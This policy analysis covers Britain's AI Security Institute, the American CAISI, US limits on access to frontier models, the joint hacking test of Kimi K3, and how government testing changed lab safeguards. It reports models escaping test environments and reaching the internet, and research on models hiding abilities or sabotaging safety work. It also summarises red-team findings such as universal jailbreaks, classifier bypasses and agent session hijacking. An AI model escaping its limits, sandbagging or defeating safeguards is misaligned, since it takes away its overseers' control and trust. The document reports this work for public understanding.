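Progress in the models explains the timing of the ten hacking posts in the first row better than the politics does. All ten appeared in 2026, at least a year after AISI was renamed, when models had begun to finish its simulated attacks. AISI had also reported testing models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities as early as May 2024, in a post whose title mentions none of them.

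AISI's work on loss of control also grew, although Washington had shown no interest in the subject. After the renaming, AISI published work on whether models can copy themselves, hide their abilities or sabotage safety research. The new crime team probably accounts for some of the posts on crime, which cover fraud, child sexual abuse images and future criminal uses of AI.

Some research on AI's effects on society also continued. AISI studied how chatbots affect what voters know, how models persuade people and why they flatter users. In April 2025 it announced 20 grants for research on society's resilience to AI, from a competition it had opened before the renaming. It also still used the word "safety", promising in May 2026 to "strengthen frontier AI safety" with Microsoft.

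A count of blog posts measures only what AISI chose to publish. The two posts on biology and chemistry surely understate its work in those areas, since AISI has good reason to keep such results secret. AISI could also have dropped unpublished work on bias without the blog showing it. Still, Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair at the time, said in the 2025 announcement that its focus had been on security from the start, and the public record mostly supports that claim.

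### CAISI's difficult year

CAISI is the American government's main point of contact with AI companies for testing. It negotiates voluntary agreements with them and runs unclassified evaluations, but companies don't have to follow its advice. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, including half of a two-year loan. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times that amount and its staff at more than three times the size of CAISI's. It also described CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

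In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer linked this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

The administration's interest in testing grew during the same period. In May, CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented the agreements as a sharp change from putting rapid innovation first. On 2 June, the president ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber security agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Later that month, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible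 Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal).

The US returned to testing about a year after it dropped the word "safety", but it moved part of the work into the security agencies. That shift may suit Britain, which has intelligence ties to the NSA. It is less useful to Japan, South Korea or Singapore, whose institutes could read CAISI's public reports but have no comparable claim to see secret ones.

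Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. He praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models and its work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Within a month, CAISI published a new report, written with AISI, on a Chinese model.

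### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which anyone could run and modify it. AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, which gave up to four days' warning before the weights were due. The assessment covers only hacking, and the institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

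The first test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model must build a working attack from a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from causing a crash up to running any code it chooses on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the leading American models averaged 76%. They reached the final stage in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never reached it, a gap too large to be due to chance.

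The second test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network with 32 steps. With a budget of 100 million tokens, the models got this far on average:

| Model | Average step reached |
| --- | --- |
| Leading American models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to.

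The model was only a short time behind the best models, though headlines focused on the finding that it was "significantly below" them. In AISI's April test of the same network, with the same budget, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, second only to Mythos Preview. By July, a model with about the same average was a few days from release as a free download.

The comparison also leaves out the effect of safeguards. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from the more capable American models.

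### Whose interest did it serve?

The US government got evidence that American models were still well ahead. Shen reported the result as a challenge to American anxiety about Chinese open-weight AI. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, cited the finding about safeguards in a letter to Lutnick as a reason to worry about Chinese models and about CAISI's lack of a permanent director.

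AISI had already planned to test Kimi K3 once the weights were public, as it had tested other Chinese models that month. Working with CAISI gave the results an American endorsement, and the Americans got to use AISI's network. A warning about a model that anyone can download is as useful in Britain as in the United States, so neither government had to give up its own priorities.

It is doubtful that the test changed Moonshot's behaviour. In October the company removed hacking-related material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want to release weights that would extend the frontier of cyber ability. On Moonshot's own test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these precautions (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). The institutes' report could have contributed to the decision, but so could China's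 proposal a week earlier for export controls on AI hacking tools, and the growing fear of AI-driven attacks worldwide.

Testing a Chinese model was also convenient for Washington, because it exposes no American company's secrets and delays no American launch. The two institutes had published joint tests of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, but AISI's blog lists no other joint test with the Americans until that of the Chinese model Kimi K3, 19 months later. The institutes may have kept comparing results on American models privately.

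Even on Chinese models, CAISI published results on fewer subjects than before. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, but Khanna wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing such results. He also wrote that in August Kimi K3 escaped from another tester's environment and reached the open internet. The joint assessment had measured how well the model could attack when told to, but not whether it would stay within its limits.

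### Did the new name protect the work or narrow it?

The Trump administration shared AISI's new focus on "security". A British body that criticised American chatbots for political bias would have been an easy target after Vance's speech, which promised to keep American AI free of what the administration considered "ideological bias". Kyle disowned the subject within the week, which removed an obvious reason for a quarrel and had little effect on AISI's research. Anthropic signed its memorandum with Britain on the day of the renaming, and AISI went on to test more unreleased models.

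Nobody knows whether Washington would have objected if AISI had kept its old name. The Japanese, Korean, Canadian and Singaporean institutes all kept "safety" in theirs, and there is no public sign that they suffered for it, though they had much less access to lose. AISI lost access twice in 2026 despite its new name.

The case that the turn narrowed AISI's work rests partly on Kyle's explicit exclusion of bias. Suppose AISI found that a model gave worse medical advice to one ethnic group. It could tell another government team, but that team would probably lack AISI's access to the unreleased model, so the company might not hear about the problem until patients were using the model. Britain gave up the chance to raise such findings early, when a lab can most easily act on them. AISI had published very little on bias before 2025, so the exclusion restricted its future work more than its existing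 work.

The evidence suggests that AISI's own research was protected up to mid-2026. Its work on loss of control grew, and it kept publishing on persuasion and elections, which are close to the subjects Kyle had ruled out. The narrowing appears mainly in joint British and American publications.

Other middle powers did not have to follow either government. In January 2026, Singapore held another round of its red teaming challenge, which had begun by looking for cultural bias. The Network, which also dropped "safety" from its name, ran its 2025 tests of privacy, crime and fraud without the United States. These institutes could still raise the subjects that Washington had dropped, but they had to approach American labs without the US government's support.

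## What happened when Washington stepped in over access in 2026?

The US government interrupted AISI's access to new American models twice in 2026, first with export controls in June and then with a request to the labs that became public in September. Britain recovered its access within weeks both times. But nobody has published the terms on which access resumed in October, and American agencies may still get each model first.

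Much of the story comes from newspapers quoting unnamed officials. The table separates those reports from published documents and statements on the record.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 June | President Trump orders a framework for early US access to new models | Published order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5; Anthropic withdraws both | Anthropic's statement; a US official confirmed the letter |
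| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for selected US organisations; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers | Both companies' statements |
| 30 June to 1 July | The controls end and Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic's statements |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only, without an AISI test | Anthropic announced the restriction; the press reported the missing test |
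| 24 September | News breaks that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from AISI | Unnamed US official; unnamed British official |
| 11 October | News breaks that the White House has reversed the request | Press report, without White House comment |
| 12 October | The AI minister says Britain will keep early access | Speech on the record |

### The order of 2 June

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which they would choose together. One clause rules out using this part of the order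 to create a compulsory licence.

As worded, the 30 days run up to a model's first release to any other partner, although several accounts described them as a period before public release. AISI, which also tests models before the public gets them, may therefore have to wait until the Americans have finished. If the 30 days ran up to the public launch, British and American testers could work at the same time. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the arrangement as a "preview before the preview", governed by a classified threshold.

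The order does not mention AISI or any other foreign institute. A lab could also decline to take part, at least on paper.

### How showing someone a model became an export

Ten days later the government used a compulsory power. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards for general use. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

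Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

American export law covers physical goods and technology, which includes the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, the law can treat this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can also tell a single company by letter that a particular item now needs a licence, without first making a rule for the whole industry.

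The June letter applied these powers to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under the department's theory, a tester in London who typed a question into Mythos 5 and read the answer was receiving an export, even though the model's weights stayed on American servers.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) considers this theory new in two respects. Earlier proposals had covered a model's weights, but this letter seemed to treat the model itself as controlled technology. It also treated remote use as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as the user received no underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

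The department cited its authority over emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep items away from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepted that a model skilled at hacking could interest such services in China or Russia, but found no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of US export controls told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the action beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

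### Did the June controls cut off AISI?

The controls came too late to stop AISI's pre-release tests. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). Anthropic also listed AISI among the groups that together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

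After the letter, AISI could not lawfully use either model without a licence, and there is no public sign that it got one. The minister said only that the models were unavailable worldwide and that Britain was "in touch with the US Government". At the time, Washington and Anthropic were arguing about whether somebody could bypass Fable's safeguards. AISI had just spent weeks on that question but could no longer use the model to help settle it.

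Downing Street asked for an exemption. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and that officials suggested any relaxation would probably apply to the whole world. The officials were nearly right. On 26 June the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that defend critical infrastructure, and four days later it lifted the controls altogether, giving Britain no special treatment at either stage.

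AISI had regained access to Mythos 5 by 25 July, the date eWeek gives for the start of the four days of tests that its August incident report was based on. The interruption therefore lasted at least 18 days and at most about six weeks.

The government may not have been thinking about foreign testers. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* suggests that export controls were a convenient weapon in its quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had earlier labelled a risk to its supply chain. On that reading, the harm to AISI was incidental. But whatever its original purpose, the policy had spread beyond Anthropic by late June. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration, yet it also restricted a model that month at the government's request. It limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term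 default", according to Japan Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September hold

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. It said it was coordinating with the US government to add more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible" (quoted in Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not tested the model, the first time a lab had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations had received the model.

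British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, according to the FT's account in The Next Web. But the Cabinet Office said publicly that AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

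eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI had lost the chance to influence this model's safeguards before launch. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, so AISI could have learned something by testing Fable as an ordinary customer, but Fable's tighter safeguards would have blocked many of the questions AISI most wanted to ask.

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners, "because they're American companies." The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the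 report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Both companies declined to comment.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Their makers had launched all three on 22 September, so by the time the story broke, it was too late to test them before release. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met Trump at the United Nations on launch day.

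The official's claim of a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had finished examining Astra before AISI received it. That is possible, and it would fit the experience of the EU, whose cyber security agency began testing Mythos 5 in September but could not get Mythos 5.1. Washington seems to have had little objection to foreigners testing a model it had already examined. The hold would then have been about who tests first, although the second tester may get the model too late for its tests to be useful.

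### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. AISI would again have access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Reuters described the change as permission for American developers to share models with Britain without getting into trouble with the administration. Neither the White House nor the two companies it had asked to hold models back responded immediately, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen, 2026).

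Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that AISI had lost access. Japan Today reports that he also said AISI had been able to examine Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most powerful model, which the company had kept from the public over safety concerns.

Argon shows that AISI had at least one important unreleased model in October, but it is weak evidence that the hold had ended. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request, so Google may have been free to share Argon throughout. A test of an unreleased Anthropic model would have been much stronger evidence.

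The interruption also lasted longer than the 17 days between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since the start of September. Nobody has said publicly when the White House first made its request or withdrew it.

### What has AISI tested since, and who goes first?

Gemini 4 Argon is the only unreleased model that the British government has named since the reversal. The government said in January that it would not give a running commentary on AISI's tests, according to Parallel Parliament, so AISI may have tested other models without an announcement. The latest posts on AISI's blog as of 26 October don't show whether it has now received Mythos 5.1. One was about why Mythos 5 had misbehaved during the July tests. Two others were about whether filtering the training data of open-weight protein models makes them safer and whether coding agents can rebuild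 biological AI tools from published papers.

American agencies probably still get first access to the models that worry them most. Narayan promised access before release, which AISI can have even if it receives a model after the Americans do. The June order gives the US government access before other partners, and nothing in the Telegraph's account or Narayan's speech suggests that Washington gave up that priority.

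AISI could lose most of its testing time if it receives models after American agencies do. If a lab finishes a covered model on 1 March and the agencies use their full 30 days, AISI would receive it on 31 March. Its light and standard rounds of tests take one to four weeks, so it would report between 7 and 28 April. A lab that had planned to launch on 1 April would have to delay by up to four weeks or launch without the British results. With rivals about to release their own models, many companies would launch without them.

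The lab could avoid this by letting both governments test at once, as AISI and its American counterpart did in 2024, but that would need Washington's agreement.

### Why did the White House change its mind?

British diplomacy is the best-supported explanation for the change reported in October. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and he has described weeks of talks with the labs and the US government. Both accounts make the British side look good, and it had good reason to claim a victory. But a comparison with June supports them. The British government lobbied then too, but it failed to get an exemption and regained access only when everyone else did. The change reported in October applied specifically to Britain, as you would expect from a successful negotiation.

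The end of the American reviews could explain the return of British access almost as well. The White House had asked the labs to wait until those reviews were complete, so the hold on any particular model was always going to end. If officials had finished with the September models by early October, British access might have returned on schedule while ministers took the credit. The Telegraph, however, described a broader permission to share models before release. Without a published request or reversal, it is difficult to tell whether Washington changed its policy or only finished its reviews.

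The companies may also have pressed for the change. They had reason to, since AISI helps them find weaknesses and OpenAI had already complained about government control of releases. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the BBC that same weekend that Britain was the best in the world at testing AI. But the White House was not reported to have asked Microsoft to hold anything back, and his praise is weak evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic applied pressure. Anthropic had publicly disputed the June directive on the day it arrived, but in September it made no public objection and appears to have complied.

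Washington may have found AISI too useful to exclude, but that usefulness probably only gave British negotiators a good argument, since AISI had been just as useful in September. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI. An administration worried about AI-driven hacking could use the extra testers.

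Rozen interprets the reversal as part of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But the administration had also recently gathered AI companies in Washington to sign an accord based on self-regulation, so its direction was unclear. If it had softened toward foreign testers in general, other countries should have benefited too, but the October reports mention only Britain.

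The most likely explanation is that Washington never meant the hold to be permanent and that British diplomacy shortened or loosened it. A change in general American policy seems the least likely cause.

### Access that needs two permissions

AISI negotiates with the labs, but its access also needs the consent of the US government, which is not a party to those agreements. Anthropic's promises to Britain cannot oblige the Commerce Department to grant a licence. The second time Washington stepped in, it reportedly needed only a request, not a legal order. The companies had watched it take two commercial models offline in one evening three months earlier. RUSI argues more generally that a company already labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse a voluntary arrangement, and that a government can command what a company previously offered freely.

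Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, concluded that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that Americans could see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern their technology from abroad. The recovery of access in October counts against the strongest version of this view, because Washington could easily have kept foreign testers out and did not.

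Unpredictable access may be harder for AISI to manage than a permanent ban. AISI can build tests and hire specialists for a model it expects in March, then not get access until April or until after the public release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the June policy for its volatility and argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

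British ministers have looked for something to bargain with. In the Lords debate in June, the minister described sovereignty as holding technologies that "no one else can do without" and pointed to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. If Britain made a component that American data centres needed, Washington would have more reason to keep AISI informed. But building a hardware industry takes years, and AISI needs access to the next model within months.

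### What did other middle powers have to lose?

None of their institutes is known to have had pre-release access, so there was little for Washington to interrupt. But their governments, banks and researchers did lose, or risk losing, the use of models already on sale or on offer.

The EU was the clearest case. Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the export controls ended the offer days later. Japan's government and some of its banks had received Mythos by 5 June. The June controls may not have applied to them if they were using the earlier version, because Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

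Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a lesson for countries as customers of AI labs rather than as testers of their models. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes him as saying the ban was "something that can happen with over-reliance on certain models" and reports his view that Canada would be at fault if it failed to diversify. Singapore's government sounded less worried. Its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), was asked in parliament how it would secure access against further American restrictions. It answered that frontier models were helpful for advanced research and cyber security but made up a small part of demand, and that it planned to use several suppliers and make the most of the models it could still get.

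That is a reasonable policy for a government that mainly wants to use AI. Singapore can accept being some months behind because most of its hospitals and firms don't need the newest model. The policy does much less for a safety institute, whose testers can't learn what an unreleased American model will do by testing an older or Chinese one. AISI also can't wait some months for access, because its pre-release tests are useful only before the launch.

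The greater loss for these countries may be the chance to gain early access in the future. Leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Chatham House. If Washington chooses the partners, a Korean or Canadian institute that wants early access will have to persuade the US government as well as the lab. Britain persuaded both in October, but it had the largest institute outside the United States and a minister who could spend weeks on the problem.

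## What did the testing change in the models and in company practice?

Labs have fixed flaws that AISI found in their safeguards, and in 2025 Anthropic redesigned one safeguard after British and American government testers got past it. It is still unclear whether a foreign institute's finding has ever delayed a release. The clearest change in company practice is that nine more companies published safety policies after the 2024 Seoul summit, but diplomats deserve at least as much credit for that as testers.

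### From a citation to a change in training

Some responses to a finding demand much more of a lab than others. Mentioning the finding in a system card, the document a lab publishes with a model, takes almost no effort and need not change the model. Fixing a flaw may take engineers a day, while redesigning a safeguard can take months. Delaying a release loses sales, and changing how the model is trained may remove some of its abilities.

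| Effect, from weakest to strongest | Best candidate | Link to a government institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lab cites a finding | OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) | Clear; OpenAI names AISI |
| The lab fixes a flaw | Fixes by OpenAI and Anthropic (2025) | Clear; both companies credit the institutes |
| The lab redesigns a safeguard | Anthropic's filters against biological misuse (2025) | Fairly clear; Anthropic credits AISI and CAISI together |
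| The lab delays or limits a release | Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | AISI tested both, but no public evidence links its findings to the decisions |
| The lab changes its training | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Possible but unproven |

The order reflects how much a lab gives up, which can differ from how much safer the public becomes. For example, a one-day fix to a flaw that let anyone get help with a dangerous virus would do more good than a two-week delay that left the model unchanged.

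### Flaws found and fixed

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with AISI and CAISI. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published alongside them, contains no figures, but it explains that both companies gave the testers tools and safeguard details that are not public. Whittaker points out in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the cooperation was voluntary.

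OpenAI was the more specific of the two companies. AISI sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the biological misuse safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Some led to engineering fixes. Others led OpenAI to change how it enforced its rules or to retrain its classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content.

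CAISI looked at another part of ChatGPT Agent and found two security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a method for hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

In the system card it published with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found several ways to make the model answer requests it should have refused. A separate monitor flagged the resulting answers, except in one case where the attack got past every layer of protection. OpenAI wrote that it was patching this weakness, but the finding apparently didn't delay the launch. The company argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many alarms and lost their account, so the danger may have been small.

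The British science department's accounts for 2025–26, cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, report that AISI identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models from more than one company before their release. The labs may not have fixed all of them. The figure also depends on how the testers count, since a dozen variations on one trick could be a dozen vulnerabilities or only one. The total is good evidence that AISI regularly gives labs flaws to work on, but poor evidence of how much safer their models became.

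Anthropic's redesign of a safeguard is the strongest effect that a company has clearly attributed to government testers. While developing its classifiers, Anthropic let the testers attack several prototypes. They disguised harmful exchanges in a way the classifiers missed. According to Anthropic, it then restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attacks rather than patching that one trick.

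Anthropic benefits from looking responsive, and its account doesn't separate AISI's contribution from CAISI's. Anthropic was still building the safeguard, so changing the design was easier than it would have been after launch. This is a good reason to involve testers early, because a lab with a finished product and a launch date would probably have patched the safeguard instead.

### Do newer safeguards take longer to defeat?

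The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. In both tests, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the model help with biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the other, roughly 40 times as long.

Much of the 40-fold difference could come from fixing known weaknesses promptly rather than from a fundamentally better design. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the 7-hour attack required the expert to find a new one. If the developer of the weaker model had fixed the known weakness, the expert might have needed hours to break that model too. Such fixes are still real progress, and they are the kind that an outside tester can most easily help with.

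AISI didn't name the two models, so they may have come from different companies. One lab may have improved its safeguards over six months, or the later model may have come from a more careful lab.

AISI attributes the progress to new layers of protection at several companies and to greater efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. AISI's testing is part of those efforts, but it did not estimate how much its testing contributed. It concluded that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into it.

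Models did not become safer just by becoming more capable. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Improving the safeguards took separate work, and the companies did most of it.

Progress was also uneven. Basic attacks that anyone could find worked on some recent models, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. For open-weight models, an attacker can cheaply remove the training to refuse, and the developer cannot patch copies already downloaded. The AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the answers these attacks produced were almost as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

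An imperfect safeguard can still delay misuse. If only a specialist with a day to spare can defeat it, most criminals will have to wait until a cheaper or less protected model becomes equally capable, and governments can use that time to prepare. A fix made on AISI's advice may therefore provide some months of protection, but probably not more.

### Has a finding ever held up a release?

The UK government claims that AISI's work "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions". That could mean that a lab once postponed a launch because of an AISI test result, or only that executives read AISI's report and launched on schedule.

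The restricted releases of 2026 have documented causes other than the testing, or causes that outsiders have not been able to establish. Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the public before AISI published its results. AISI probably had the model by then, so it could have influenced the decision in private, but Anthropic's own fears about hacking are enough to explain it. The US government was responsible for the withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol.

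Google's decision to keep Gemini 4 Argon from the public is a more interesting possible example of testing affecting company practice. But the British minister who announced that AISI had examined the model did not say whether the tests came before the decision or contributed to it.

In August 2026 OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) attributes the pause to an unreleased model that reached outside systems during OpenAI's own cyber testing. About two weeks earlier, AISI had reported its own incident, and one of the models involved was from OpenAI. That report may have added to the pressure to pause, but what happened in OpenAI's own testing was already a sufficient reason.

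Secrecy could easily hide a delay caused by AISI. Labs seldom announce launch dates far ahead, so they can move one by a week without outsiders noticing. AISI's contracts and its dealings with security agencies may prevent it from disclosing the reason. A lab could also respond to a bad result by releasing a weaker version of the model, or by leaving out a feature the public never knew about.

AISI seems less likely to have caused a long or repeated delay to a major model. Such a delay would be hard to keep secret, because customers, investors and rivals would look for an explanation, and British ministers would be tempted to claim credit when MPs asked what the voluntary system had achieved.

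### Safety policies after the Seoul summit

Governments can also change what labs do by changing what people expect of a responsible lab. The best example is the frontier safety policy, a published document in which a company explains how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

The American evaluator METR, not AISI or the British government, introduced the concept of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to METR's own comparison of them, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first policy that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in October 2023, encouraged other frontier companies to publish theirs before the Bletchley Park summit.

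The request became a formal promise at the summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies, and later four more, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

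Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published full policies of this kind before the Seoul summit. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived. That timing is good evidence that the summit caused at least some of them to act, because three companies working independently would be unlikely to finish in the same month.

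Publishing a policy is easier than adopting one that could stop a product. METR compared what the twelve documents contained:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 |
| Some form of internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights from theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
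| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that aims to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

A quarter of the policies had no conditions for halting a release, even though the Seoul promise was partly about when to stop. The other eight companies had not published a policy.

Companies can also change their safety commitments, since they wrote these policies themselves. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. The group is campaigning for a binding federal law, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary promises fail.

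When a lab's policy sets a threshold, a test result can oblige the lab to act. Suppose a lab has promised stronger protection for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If AISI shows that a new model gives that help, the lab must either add the protection or explain why AISI is wrong. This gives AISI some influence without any legal power, although the company still judges whether the model has reached the threshold.

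Under the Seoul text, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments and other bodies that those governments deem appropriate. The home government of Anthropic and OpenAI is the United States, so the norm that Britain and South Korea had helped to spread gave their own institutes no claim on American labs.

Since then, laws have become a rival explanation for the policies. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices align with the California law and the EU's code of practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that most of the rules it compares protect whistleblowers, which the Seoul commitments do not.

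The Seoul summit may have made it easier for legislators to require a safety policy, since companies had already agreed to write one. But a Californian bill had proposed compulsory safety protocols in February 2024, three months before the summit. The policies published up to early 2025 are therefore much better evidence of the summit's effect than anything labs do now, because labs now also have to satisfy regulators.

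Most of this influence belongs to the two host governments rather than their institutes. South Korea's institute didn't open until six months after the summit. AISI played a more technical part, announcing a conference in September 2024 for companies and researchers to speed up the design of the policies, according to its blog archive. Companies that had promised a policy but didn't know how to write one could have learned a good deal there.

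### Who gets the credit for safety cases?

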